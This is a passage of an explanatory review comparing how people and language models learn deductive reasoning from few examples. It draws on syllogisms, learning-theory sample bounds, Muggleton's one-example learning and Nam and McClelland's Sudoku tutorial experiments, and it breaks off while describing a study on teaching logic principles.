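# Learning Logical Reasoning from Few Examples in Language Models and People

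## What it means to learn logical reasoning from a few examples

Logical reasoning, or deduction, is drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises, the statements a reasoner starts from, are true. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from inferring what is merely likely and from inference that relies on knowledge of the world. For example, filling in the last empty square of a sudoku row is deduction, but a detective's conclusion that the butler probably did it is not.

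A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights, that has learned to predict text. One reason to doubt that such a model can learn a new kind of logical reasoning from a handful of examples is a common argument about concepts in general. Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, argues that people learn concepts from one example or a few, while statistical machine learning usually takes tens of thousands. Current models can carry out long deductions. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computation that had stood since the late 1970s. How a learner acquires this ability, and from how much data, remains open.

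The logical reasoning to be learned is deductive, but learning it from examples requires induction, which Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, defines as inferring a general pattern from specific cases. Induction does not guarantee a correct conclusion, so a learner can see ten correct deductions and still infer the wrong rule.

### Valid form and four degrees of novelty

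Here is an argument in made-up words. All wugs are blumps. No blumps are daxes. So no wugs are daxes.

An argument is valid when its form alone guarantees that the conclusion is true if the premises are true. Any argument of the form "all A are B, no B are C, so no A are C" is valid, even if one of its terms is a made-up word like "wug". The argument "all whales are swimmers, no swimmers are mammals, so no whales are mammals" has this form, so it is valid even though its conclusion is false. The conclusion is false because the second premise is false.

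Two-premise arguments of this sort are called syllogisms. Each premise uses one of four quantifiers (all, some, none, some are not) and can put its two terms in either order, so there are only 64 possible pairs of premises. Eisape and colleagues count 27 pairs that imply something about the two outer terms. For the other 37, the correct answer is "nothing follows".

Suppose a learner has studied the wug argument and now faces a test. The test items can be new to four different degrees.

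The mildest form of generalization is to new content, where the same rule applies to other words, such as glorps, fendles and mips. Even this can be difficult. Psychologists have long known that people more readily produce a conclusion that is true in the real world, whether or not it follows from the premises, so a learner who reasons correctly about made-up wugs may make mistakes about whales.

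Next, a problem can be new in length, with the same rule applied in a longer chain. If all wugs are blumps, all blumps are toves, all toves are fibs, and no fibs are daxes, then no wugs are daxes. The learner has to repeat a familiar step and keep track of its place in the chain.

A new form is a rule that the training examples did not show. For instance, swapping the quantifiers in the original gives the premises "no wugs are blumps" and "all blumps are daxes". If there are any blumps, it follows that some daxes are not wugs. The tempting conclusion is again that no wugs are daxes, but this is wrong because the daxes may include every wug as well as every blump. Eisape and colleagues analysed data from an online experiment with 139 participants, in which people gave the correct conclusion to this form 3% of the time and overwhelmingly chose the tempting one.

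The last degree is a new kind of task, such as working out who can sit where when four people sit in a row, Ann is somewhere to the left of Ben, and Cal is not at either end. Practice on syllogisms may or may not help with this, and the only way to find out is to test it.

The swapped syllogism also shows why the degrees need separate tests. A learner might have noticed only that an "all" and a "no" in the premises go with a "no" in the conclusion. That is a statistical shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the logical reason for it. A learner using this shortcut would answer every problem with new content correctly, and the longer chain too, but would fail when the form changes.

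### What an example contains, and how to count examples

An annotated example is a reasoning problem with a checkable answer, presented with the correct answer and sometimes with a worked solution or an explanation. For the wug argument, an answer-only annotation is the word "valid". A worked solution gives the steps: take any wug; it is a blump; no blump is a dax; so it is not a dax. An explanation gives the reason the steps are allowed, for instance that whatever is true of every member of a group is true of every member of its subgroups.

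Yes-or-no answers and explanations differ greatly in how much they convey. A yes-or-no answer rules out only the rules that would have given the other answer, and a learner cannot be sure it will eliminate more than half of those remaining. An explanation can state the rule outright. *MetaLogic* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction in the data built for machines, between one-sentence rationales, which justify an answer without revealing the procedure, and chains of reasoning, which reveal it. Its own dataset adds more detail. For 1,000 passages from law and business school entrance tests, it marks which statements support or rebut which others, how each statement breaks down into logical parts, and how certain it is. Such detail is expensive, at an average of $2.20 a passage, and hard to annotate reliably. When two trained annotators marked which statements connect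 to which, their agreement score was about 43, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It therefore matters a good deal whether a learner reported to have needed "ten examples" received ten yes-or-no answers or ten explanations.

It also matters what "number of examples" refers to, because it can mean three things: the number of distinct examples, the number of practice attempts, or all the data the learner has ever seen. A student who works through ten syllogisms a hundred times each has seen ten distinct examples and made a thousand practice attempts, and a write-up could accurately report either number. The third count includes a lifetime of talk and schooling for an adult, and a vast body of text for a language model.

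Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy on new items, and it normally counts distinct examples. That count matters to someone trying to save annotators' time, while the amount of practice on those examples matters to someone paying for computing. A claim that machines learn less efficiently than people needs to compare distinct examples, practice and prior experience. Comparisons often mix these measures, setting a person's ten distinct examples against everything a model has read.

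Language models learn from data in several ways, and the data used in each is counted separately. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Chang and Bergen (2023) report in *Language Model Behavior* that models of that time were usually pretrained on between 5 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a chosen task, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to reduce errors, usually over several passes through the same examples. For in-context learning, the user puts examples in the prompt, typically between 1 and 100, which help the model do better on the next item. This doesn't change the weights, so the model retains nothing from the examples after the conversation ends.

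A syllogism that is new to the fine-tuning set can still be familiar to the model, because pretraining text contains logic textbooks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes a related distinction between situations new to a system and situations new to both the system and its developers. The second standard is much harder to meet because it also excludes success that comes from knowledge the developers built in.

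### Why prior knowledge decides how many examples are needed

Prior knowledge is whatever a learner brings to the first example, from its built-in structure or from earlier experience. Without it, a learner could not tell which rule is correct until it had seen the complete set of examples, because infinitely many rules fit the examples seen so far.

In the Number Game, a psychology experiment, participants see one or more numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which other numbers belong. If the only example is 16, the concept could be even numbers, square numbers, powers of two, numbers ending in 6, or, as Ellis points out, "odds but also 16". People who had seen only 16 rated 64 as about 50% likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that powers of two belonged.

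Simple arithmetic explains that change of mind if the examples are random draws from the concept, as Ellis assumes apart from a small allowance for noise. Up to 100 there are 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers, so a draw of 16 has probability 1/7 if the concept is powers of two and 1/50 if it is even numbers, a ratio of about 7. Over four draws, the ratio grows to about 2,600. But the concept "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" fits the four examples about nine times better than the powers of two do. Nobody proposes it, because people consider such a rule very unlikely before they see any numbers. Ellis names this prior as a key reason why human learning is so efficient.

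The prior helps less with rules that have a complex logical structure. The same work uses an earlier experiment in which 1,596 people tried to learn 112 logical concepts defined over the size, colour and shape of figures. They marked which figures in a small batch belonged to the concept, saw the right answers, and moved on to the next batch, seeing about 75 examples per concept. Most of the learning happened in the first 12 of the 25 batches, or about 36 figures, and a few concepts were too hard for nearly everyone. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) gave language models a similar task in four experiments. The models' progress closely resembled people's. Both learned rules built from "and", "or" and "not" most easily, and the models struggled with rules that needed "all" or "there exists". Whether a few examples are enough depends on both the rule and the learner.

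Learning theory makes the dependence exact. Imagine a learner that starts with a list H of candidate rules, crosses out every rule that an example contradicts, and then uses any rule still standing. Call a rule bad if it gets more than a fraction e of items wrong. A randomly drawn example exposes a bad rule with probability greater than e, so the rule escapes m independent examples with probability at most (1 − e)^m, which is no more than exp(−em). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules on the list, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × exp(−em). Require that chance to be no greater than d, solve for m, and the result is

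m = (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

With that many examples, the surviving rule has an error of at most e with probability at least 1 − d. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit the result to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. The result is part of a framework called probably approximately correct learning, in which "approximately" refers to e and "probably" refers to d.

The term ln|H| represents the prior knowledge. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in their Princeton lecture notes *COS 511*, interpret it as a description length, the space needed to give each rule on the list its own name. They also describe a classroom demonstration of the danger of long lists. Schapire asked students to guess yes-or-no labels for a run of numbers, then compared their guesses with the true labels, which came from coin flips. The student who did best on the first ten got only 20% of them wrong,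 but got 40% of the next ten wrong. With enough guesses in the room, one was bound to fit the first ten well by luck, and a learner with a long list of candidate rules can likewise find one that fits its examples by luck.

To apply the formula, suppose ten yes/no features describe every argument (such as whether the first premise begins with "all" or the second contains a "no"), and the learner must work out which arguments are valid. With e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the learner should be at least 90% accurate with 95% confidence.

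| What the learner assumes about the rule | Candidate rules | ln of that number | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is one feature or its negation | 20 | 3.0 | 60 |
| It is a conjunction of features, none negated | 2^10 = 1,024 | 6.9 | 100 |
| It is a conjunction, negations allowed | 3^10 = 59,049 | 11.0 | 140 |
| It could be anything | 2^1024 | 709.8 | 7,128 |

A conjunction joins conditions with "and". There are 3^10 of them because each of the ten features can be required, forbidden or ignored. The last row is so large because ten yes/no features distinguish 1,024 items, and a rule can include or exclude each one independently. The learner in that row applies the same method to the same items as the others, and it needs over a hundred times as many examples as the learner in the top row only because it rules nothing out in advance. The formula does not depend on whether the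 learner is a person or a machine.

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so lengthening the list adds relatively few examples. Going from 20 rules to 59,049 only a little more than doubles the number needed. Accuracy has a larger effect, since halving the permitted error doubles the number.

These numbers of examples are enough, but a learner may need far fewer. Schapire and Xi (2008) describe the result as an upper bound in *COS 511*, notes from an earlier year of the Princeton course, and course notes from the University of Washington add that tighter measures than ln|H| exist. If all 1,024 items turn up equally often, nine random examples are enough to single out one of the 20 simplest rules with 95% confidence, whereas the formula gives 60. Even the learner that rules nothing out would succeed with fewer than 2,000 examples, by memorising every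 item it sees and guessing on the rest. A teacher can single out one of the 20 rules with just two examples, by choosing arguments that are both labelled valid and that agree on one feature but differ on the other nine.

That teacher violates the theorem's assumption that training and test items are random draws from the same source. This assumption also limits how far the bound applies to reasoning. The bound may cover new content if the features don't depend on the specific words. It gives no guarantee for longer chains, unseen forms or different tasks, because those test items come from a different source.

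### Learning from a single example

Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, considers the extreme case of learning from a single example. An IQ test might ask, "If 'alice' becomes 'ECILA', what does 'bert' become?" Most people answer "TREB", reversing the letters and capitalizing them. They infer this rule from one example, although the rule "always answer ECILA" also fits it.

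Muggleton evaluates a candidate rule by its size and its generality. Size measures how improbable the rule was beforehand, so a short rule made of familiar pieces has a small size. Generality is the probability that a randomly drawn item satisfies the rule. A rule that lets any word go with any other has generality 1, and an example that fits it is no evidence for it, since every example would fit. For a single example, the best rule has the smallest sum of size and the logarithm of generality. The same reasoning applies in the Number Game, where the powers of two are a better hypothesis than the even numbers because they are narrower, and better than a bare list of the examples because they are simpler.

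If the true rule has generality g, the expected error after one example is at most 4.66 × g, which is under 5% when g is below 0.01. Muggleton concludes that learning from one example works only when the target is very specific.

DeepLog, a program Muggleton wrote to test this, works in two stages. It first searches a library of 62 basic operations for the shortest sequence that turns "alice" into "ECILA". That sequence takes a letter off the front, capitalises it, puts it on a new pile, and repeats this for all five letters. Written out directly, it makes a program of 16 clauses. DeepLog then searches for the smallest program that produces the same sequence, trying more specific programs before more general ones. The result has 5 clauses, uses 4 of the 62 operations, and contains a loop, so it handles words of any length. This takes less than a second on a laptop. The program's generality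 is about 1 in 7,740, so its expected accuracy is above 99.94%. DeepLog also learned a general escape plan for a 16-storey building from one route, and a pattern of repeating letters from one string.

The theory explains why one example can be enough for a learner that already has the right parts, but it doesn't explain where the parts come from, beyond the suggestion that people accumulate specific concepts over a lifetime and that each one makes later searches shorter. Muggleton built up the library of 62 operations by working through 57 different problems, and the theory assumes that the library contains every piece the rule needs and that the example has no errors. People also start with a library. Muggleton cites estimates that an adult knows between 10,000 and 42,000 words, "uppercase" and "reverse" among them, and concedes that it is unclear how anyone picks those two out of so many.

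For syllogisms, the guarantee is much stronger for learning a single form than for learning the complete rule that separates valid combinations of premises and conclusion from invalid ones. There are 64 pairs of premises and 8 possible conclusions, so 512 combinations. If these are equally common, the single form behind the wug argument has a generality of 1/512, or about 0.002, and one example should bring the expected error below 1%. At least 27 of the 512 combinations are valid, so the complete rule has a generality of at least 0.05, and the lowest error bound the formula gives after one example is about 25%. One example may therefore be enough to apply a form to new content, but on this account it is not enough to teach the complete rule.

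### Skill, and what it cost to acquire

If prior knowledge can stand in for examples, a high score is weak evidence of how well a learner learns. Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because an experimenter can produce as much of it as desired with unlimited priors or training data. For example, a person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things, while a chess program need not have learned anything.

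One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Whether or not sample efficiency amounts to intelligence, comparing how efficiently learners pick up logic from examples requires an account of what each one already knew.

Chollet also sorts generalisation into degrees that roughly match the four degrees of novelty. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task after dense practice, which includes new content and often new length. Broad generalisation means handling situations within a family of related tasks that the developers did not foresee, which is closer to handling an unseen form. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

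Chollet argues that a fair comparison between people and machines needs a test that states what knowledge it assumes and assumes only what people have from birth: a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The test should exclude acquired knowledge, including language. By that standard, no syllogism in words could be a fair test for either. Someone who reads for the first time that all wugs are blumps has known what "all" means since early childhood, and a language model has been trained on an enormous number of sentences containing the word before anyone shows it a syllogism.

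## How people learn a deductive strategy from one worked puzzle

Sudoku puzzles remove some of this head start because their digits serve only as labels and some adults have never solved one. In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) used them to measure how quickly people learn an unfamiliar deduction. They walked each of 271 adults through one puzzle, gave them 25 more to practise on, and then tested them on 64 puzzles that differed from the practice ones in controlled ways. They never stated the technique as a general rule.

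### The hidden single

A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes, each of which must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Suppose a grid is empty apart from nine digits. Column 1 has a 2, a 6 and a 3 in its bottom three cells. There are 4s in row 2, column 5; row 3, column 8; and row 6, column 2. There are 8s in row 2, column 8; row 4, column 9; and row 5, column 3. Which digit belongs in the top cell of column 1?

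Sudoku players solve this with a technique they call the hidden single. They choose a digit and check whether it could go anywhere else in the column.

| Cell in column 1 | Could it hold a 4? | Could it hold an 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (the goal) | Yes | Yes |
| Row 2 | No, row 2 already has a 4 | No, row 2 already has an 8 |
| Row 3 | No, row 3 already has a 4 | Yes |
| Rows 4, 5 and 6 | No, their box already has a 4 | No, their box already has an 8 |
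| Rows 7, 8 and 9 | No, they already have digits | No, they already have digits |

The column must contain a 4, and only the top cell can hold it, so the answer is 4. An 8 would also fit in the top cell, but it could go in row 3 instead. The hard part is seeing that a digit isn't necessarily the answer just because it fits, since 1, 5, 7 and 9 would fit there too.

In every puzzle in the experiment, the target digit (here the 4) and a distractor (here the 8) each appeared three times, so participants could not tell them apart by counting. Three other digits appeared in the relevant row or column, and the remaining four appeared nowhere. Blue shading marked the row or column and green marked the goal, so participants did not have to work out where to apply the technique, as they would in an ordinary Sudoku.

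The argument still holds if the digits 4 and 9 are swapped or the columns become rows. This let the experimenters build puzzles that looked new but required the same reasoning.

### One tutorial, 25 practice puzzles and 64 tests

Nam and McClelland recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 1,985 people who entered, they kept only the 271 who failed a 4 × 4 Sudoku and reported never having completed a Sudoku of any size. The technique was therefore very likely new to them. The screening also excluded everyone who could solve a small grid unaided, so the 271 were probably weaker at this kind of reasoning than adults in general.

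Each participant had a different tutorial puzzle. The tutorial began with one sentence giving the rules of Sudoku and two warm-up exercises, in which participants found the repeated digit in a faulty column and filled the last gap in an otherwise complete one. Participants then eliminated cells step by step. To show that a 1 had to go in the green cell, for example, they clicked on the 1 that ruled out a particular purple cell, then on the 1 that ruled out three cells in its box, and so on until only the green cell remained. A wrong click brought up an explanation, and participants had to correct the mistake before they could continue. They then did a similar exercise with the distractor, which left one blue cell that nothing ruled out. The instructions always referred to particular digits and colours, and gave no hint that the reasoning would work on any other puzzle.

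The 25 practice puzzles varied little. For example, a participant whose tutorial puzzle had its goal in the eighth cell of column 7, and whose digits were 1, 3, 5 and 7, practised only on that cell, with only those digits as targets and distractors. Participants had unlimited time and attempts. After each wrong answer, they saw an explanation of that mistake. If they entered the distractor, for instance, they saw another cell where it could have gone. Once they found the right digit, they also saw why it couldn't go in any other cell. Participants who answered correctly on the first attempt were only told they were right, so those who made more mistakes received more teaching.

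In the test, participants had one attempt and two minutes for each puzzle, and learned only whether each answer was right. The puzzles could differ from the practice ones in the set of target digits, the use of a row or a column, and the position of the goal. The 64 puzzles covered all 16 combinations of these changes, and only four matched the practice range in every respect. The test covers only one of the four degrees of novelty, new content, because the rule, the number of cells to eliminate and the kind of problem stayed the same.

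### Who learned the strategy, and how quickly

Nam and McClelland counted a participant as a "solver" if their accuracy, estimated from their practice results, was above 80% by the 25th puzzle. Eighty-eight people, about a third, qualified. Someone guessing between the two frequent digits would have less than a 1% chance of getting 75% of the practice puzzles right, so few if any of the 88 could have qualified by luck.

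The psychologists used people's mistakes to find out when each person learned the strategy, because a right answer could be a lucky guess, while a wrong one shows how far the person has got. In the puzzle above, someone who enters a 6 has not noticed that column 1 already has one. Someone who enters a 5 has avoided that mistake but overlooked that the clues outside the column are all 4s and 8s. Someone who enters an 8 has probably narrowed the choice to those two digits without finishing the deduction. Together with the full deduction, this gives four strategies.

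| Strategy | Digits to choose from | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess any digit | 9 | 11.1% |
| Avoid digits already in the row or column | 6 | 16.7% |
| Choose between the two digits that appear three times | 2 | 50% |
| Carry out the full deduction | 1 | 100% |

The psychologists assumed that each person used one strategy at a time, occasionally slipped, and could switch only to a better strategy. Under these assumptions, there are 3,276 possible sequences of strategies across the 25 puzzles. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of unseen states from visible results, to assign each sequence a probability based on the person's answers and the group's overall progress. Suppose someone enters a digit that appears nowhere in the grid on the first puzzle, the distractor on the second and third, and the target on the other 22. Most likely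 they were choosing between the two frequent digits by the second puzzle and mastered the deduction around the fourth. The psychologists considered the full strategy mastered at the first puzzle where the probability that the person was using it passed 50%.

By this measure, 35.2% of the 88 solvers were using a successful strategy from the first practice puzzle, 54.5% by the third, 79.5% by the fifth and 94.3% by the tenth. The 31 people who had the strategy from the first puzzle, and so apparently learned it from the tutorial alone, were 11% of all participants. The 48 who had it by the third puzzle were 18%.

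The dates are estimates, because a person guessing between two digits gets three in a row right one time in eight, which looks just like early mastery. They also depend a little on the threshold used. Nam and McClelland's *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, the 2021 version of the study, used a threshold of 60% and estimated that 48.9% of solvers had reached the full strategy by the third puzzle and 93.2% by the tenth. It also found the participants' answers about 52 times as probable if their changes of strategy were sudden as if they were gradual.

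Most of the other 183 participants got stuck choosing between the two frequent digits. By the end of practice, this strategy accounted for about 80% of their answers. This statistical shortcut narrows nine digits to two, and the distractor was included to keep it from narrowing them further. Some people moved beyond the shortcut late, and 22 of those who missed the criterion scored above 75% on the test. Counting these 22 as learners would raise the total to 110, or 41% of participants.

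Learners had more help than the number of practice puzzles suggests. The tutorial explained every elimination in its one puzzle, and learners got a further explanation after every mistake in practice. No comparison group saw the same puzzles with only the answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the examples. The 2021 version predicted that most people would learn far more slowly without explanations, if at all. It also suggested that stating the general rule outright, as online Sudoku guides often do, might raise the success rate.

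### How far the strategy carried over

The solvers transferred the strategy almost completely. When the target and distractor were digits that had never had those roles in practice, neither accuracy nor speed changed measurably, even in the first 16 test puzzles. Moving the goal cell made people about 8% slower at first and 6% slower later, and lowered their accuracy in the last 48 puzzles from 95% to 93%. Nam and McClelland attribute this to where people were looking. A quarter of the test puzzles kept the old goal cell, so it remained the most likely place for the next goal.

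Switching between rows and columns slowed people more than changing the digits did. In the first 16 test puzzles it raised the average solution time from 19.6 to 24.5 seconds, but in the remaining 48 the difference was only half a second. Accuracy dipped slightly at first, to around 85%, a drop too small to be certain of, though a pilot study had found one of similar size. People may have had an abstract strategy from the start and needed time to fit it to the new layout, or they may have learned a procedure for columns and adapted it to rows by analogy. In 2021 Nam and McClelland suggested that new digits were easier because algebra teaches people to treat one number as a stand-in for any other, whereas people seldom need to turn a grid on its side.

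These results cover only people who had already done well during practice. They are good evidence that someone who learns this deduction from one cell and four digits usually learns it in a general form, but they do not show that a typical adult would learn it.

### Explaining the strategy, and the part played by schooling

After the test, participants solved one more puzzle and described their method in enough detail for someone else to copy it. Two raters judged the descriptions. Nam and McClelland compared 80 solvers, who had stayed accurate throughout the test, with 42 people who had kept guessing between two digits. Everyone in both groups had got the last puzzle right. The raters judged 79% of the solvers' descriptions valid, compared with 12% of the guessers'. Neither rater found any solver's description clearly wrong.

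Both raters accepted the descriptions of 60 solvers, who scored 95.2% on the test. The other 20, whose descriptions at least one rater found unclear, scored 92.1%. In practice, the solvers who later gave clear descriptions had scored lower than the rest, 87.3% against 91.8%. Their higher test score fits earlier findings that students who explain material to themselves are better at applying it to new problems. But they had made more mistakes in practice and so had received more explanations, and those explanations may account for some of the difference in test scores. They also wrote their descriptions after 64 test puzzles, and some may have put the rule into words only when asked.

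Of the nine mathematics courses that participants were asked about, only high-school algebra and geometry independently predicted how many puzzles they solved. None of the 40 people who had taken neither course met the criterion for solvers. The probability of this would be less than one in a million if they had been as likely as everyone else to meet it. But only 44% of those who had taken both courses were solvers. Years of education alone explained about 3% of the variation in puzzles solved, and adding the two courses raised this to about 17%.

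This does not establish that the courses caused the success, because people who find such reasoning easy may be more likely to take geometry. The psychologists suspect that mathematics lessons give practice in following explanations and justifying answers, and that people who can keep several relations in mind at once also get more out of those lessons. (Each hidden single requires combining several relations, about as many as any novice managed in an earlier study of full Sudokus.) Testing the effect of the lessons would require following students through them. Whatever the cause, the people who learned quickly had much more to draw on in the tutorial than one sentence about the rules of Sudoku.

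### A neural network on the same puzzles

In the 2021 version, Nam and McClelland trained a neural network on puzzles from the same narrow practice range. They used a recurrent relational network, a design that other researchers had used to solve full Sudokus. It has one unit for each of the 81 cells. In each round of computation, every cell receives a message from each of the 20 cells that share its row, column or box, adds the messages together and updates its own state. The same weights produce every message, so whatever the network learns about how one cell constrains another applies throughout the grid, and it doesn't have to learn separately that rows work like columns.

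The network needed 300 different puzzles, and around 100,000 presentations in total according to the 2024 paper, to approach the solvers' accuracy. After training, it solved almost every test puzzle with a new goal position, or with a row in place of a column. It solved none with new target digits, a change that had not lowered people's accuracy. The network shared weights across positions but not across digits, so learning when a cell must hold a 3 did not help it work out when a cell must hold an 8.

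Nam and McClelland then rebuilt the network with 729 units, one for every pairing of a cell with a digit, and shared the weights across all of them. This version needed only 25 different puzzles, the same number the participants had practised on, and it handled new digits as well as new positions. But it needed 40,000 presentations, or about 1,600 per puzzle. In a 2023 revision of *Systematic human learning and generalization from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback* (2021), they report that the network's accuracy often swung up and down during training, so they tested it at the points where it was most accurate.

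The network's designers built in the fact that digits are interchangeable, which cut the number of distinct puzzles from 300 to 25 and left less to learn from examples. This makes the network less flexible. Because it treats all digits alike, it could not learn KenKen, a similar puzzle in which groups of digits must combine arithmetically to give a stated number. People can treat digits as labels in one puzzle and as quantities in the next.

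The network started from scratch and received only correct answers, while the participants received explanations and had spent decades using numbers. The two needed very different amounts of practice, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of earlier experience.

Later networks trained from scratch also needed far more examples than people. In *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning* (2022), Nam, Abdool and colleagues trained small networks of the type behind language models on 110,000 hidden singles, but the networks still did little better than chance on rows, columns and digits outside the training range. In *Continual Learning and Out of Distribution Generalization in a Systematic Reasoning Task* (2023), Abdool, Nam and McClelland achieved reliable transfer by teaching the component skills first and modifying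 the network, but this still took about 20,000 examples.

### A language model on the same puzzles

A language model's pretraining text probably includes a good deal about Sudoku. In the 2023 revision, Nam and McClelland gave the puzzles to text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, describing each grid as a list of positions and digits. With no examples in the prompt, the model solved none of 50 puzzles and generally answered with digits that appeared nowhere in the grid. With four examples that gave only the answers, it solved 3 out of 50.

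Four examples with full worked solutions raised the score to 27. It rose to 35 when two of the four solutions began with the distractor, showed that it could also go elsewhere, and then moved on to the target. The worked solutions identified the two frequent digits, so a model that copied only that step and then guessed would get about 25 right. A score of 27 is therefore no evidence of deduction. A score of 35 is better evidence, because guessing this way would produce a score that high only about three times in a thousand, but it is still far below the solvers' 95%.

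The model could define the hidden single technique correctly but could not apply it reliably. Some of the solvers used the strategy almost without error but described it vaguely. Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language*, later tested five language models on complete 6 × 6 Sudokus. One had limited success in solving them, and none could explain its solutions in terms of a strategy. Both tests used models that are now well out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

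## Whether people learn logic in general from a few examples

The Sudoku solvers learned one deduction from one worked puzzle and some practice. Comparisons of people with machines often draw a much larger conclusion from achievements of this kind. Laid out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. People master new reasoning tasks from a few examples.
2. This shows that they learn logical reasoning itself from a few examples.
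3. A machine that needs far more examples is learning something else.

Different writers make different parts of the claim. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argue that people learn from few examples, using handwritten characters and video games as their cases. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), Tal Linzen notes that language models train on far more text than any child hears, and argues that tests should reward models that generalise from less, as people do. Neither work makes a claim about learning deduction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to the claim about machines. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues list him among the critics who consider reliable abstract reasoning a crucial missing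 part of current AI.

Inferring that someone who has mastered a task has mastered logic (premise 2) is plausible on one view of reasoning. Dasgupta and colleagues describe this view as holding that a reasoner operates on variables that can stand for anything, and so can infer "Y is smaller than X" from "X is bigger than Y" whatever X and Y are. A person who learned this ability from a few examples should be able to use it outside the lessons, and many hours of teaching should strengthen it. Psychologists have tested both expectations.

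### Forty hours of logic and four cards

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show D, F, 3 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check this rule: if one side of a card shows a D, the other side shows a 3?

The answer is D and 7. A D without a 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. The 3 doesn't matter, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3. This is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. According to Cresswell and Speelman's *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020), around 10% of the general population solve it. The usual mistake is to choose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions.

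People may draw four inferences from an "if" statement, but only two are valid. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) gives rough figures for how many people draw each one.

| Inference from "if there is a D, then there is a 3" | Valid? | People who draw it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a D, so there is a 3 (modus ponens) | Yes | about 100% |
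| There is no 3, so there is no D (modus tollens) | Yes | about 60% |
| There is a 3, so there is a D (affirming the consequent) | No | about 75% |
| There is no D, so there is no 3 (denying the antecedent) | No | about 55% |

In 1986 Patricia Cheng and colleagues taught people all four, along with the difference between "if" and "if and only if", in a 40-hour course. Attridge and Inglis report that the course did not significantly improve people's performance on four selection tasks.

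Attridge and Inglis hesitate to conclude that the course taught nothing. Cheng's four problems came with varying stories attached, and some researchers doubt that the selection task measures reasoning with "if". The figures above give some support to that doubt. Seeing why the 7 matters requires modus tollens, and about 60% of people accept modus tollens when someone sets it out for them, but only a tenth solve the task. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* (Macchi, Poli and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar gap in an earlier experiment, where only 13% of participants trained in logic solved the selection task, against 5% of the untrained, although many of them could say correctly when an "if" statement is true or false.

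So the students may well have learned the rules, but they failed to recognise a problem that called for them. Someone who had learned logic in general would recognise it.

### A year of mathematics

Since Plato, educators have assumed that mathematics teaches people to think logically. Attridge and Inglis tested this on students in England aged about 16, when they can drop mathematics. At the start and end of a school year, 44 mathematics students and 38 English literature students judged the same 32 abstract inferences, eight of each kind in the table. The mathematics course had no lessons on "if", and only one of the 929 questions in its examinations from 2009 to 2011 included an explicit "if ... then" sentence.

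The literature students' answers hardly changed. The mathematics students accepted modus ponens more often and the other three inferences less often. This was an improvement for the two invalid inferences but not for modus tollens, which is valid. These students increasingly treated "if there is a D, then there is a 3" as irrelevant to cards without a D.

By a logician's standard, someone who accepts all four inferences gets 16 of the 32 items right, and someone who accepts only modus ponens gets 24. The mathematics students moved part of the way from 16 towards 24, but continuing in that direction wouldn't get them to 32. Attridge and Inglis suggest that this is because solving equations gives students repeated practice in modus ponens, as they assume that an equation holds and deduce what follows, while modus tollens becomes routine only when they later learn proof by contradiction.

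The psychologists measured general intelligence and the habit of checking a first answer, and the change did not depend on gains in either. But the students had chosen their subjects, so a year of compulsory mathematics might not have the same effect on everyone. Even these students, after a year of daily deduction, got better at one inference and worse at another.

### Which examples carry over

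*Approaches to Foster Transfer of Formal Principles* (Schalk, Saalbach and Stern, 2016) makes a better case for learning from a few examples. The researchers gave 120 university students in Switzerland, none with training in logic, a booklet to study for up to an hour. It covered five principles: "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". For each one, a truth table showed whether the whole statement is true for every combination of true and false parts. Four groups received the same principles in different forms.

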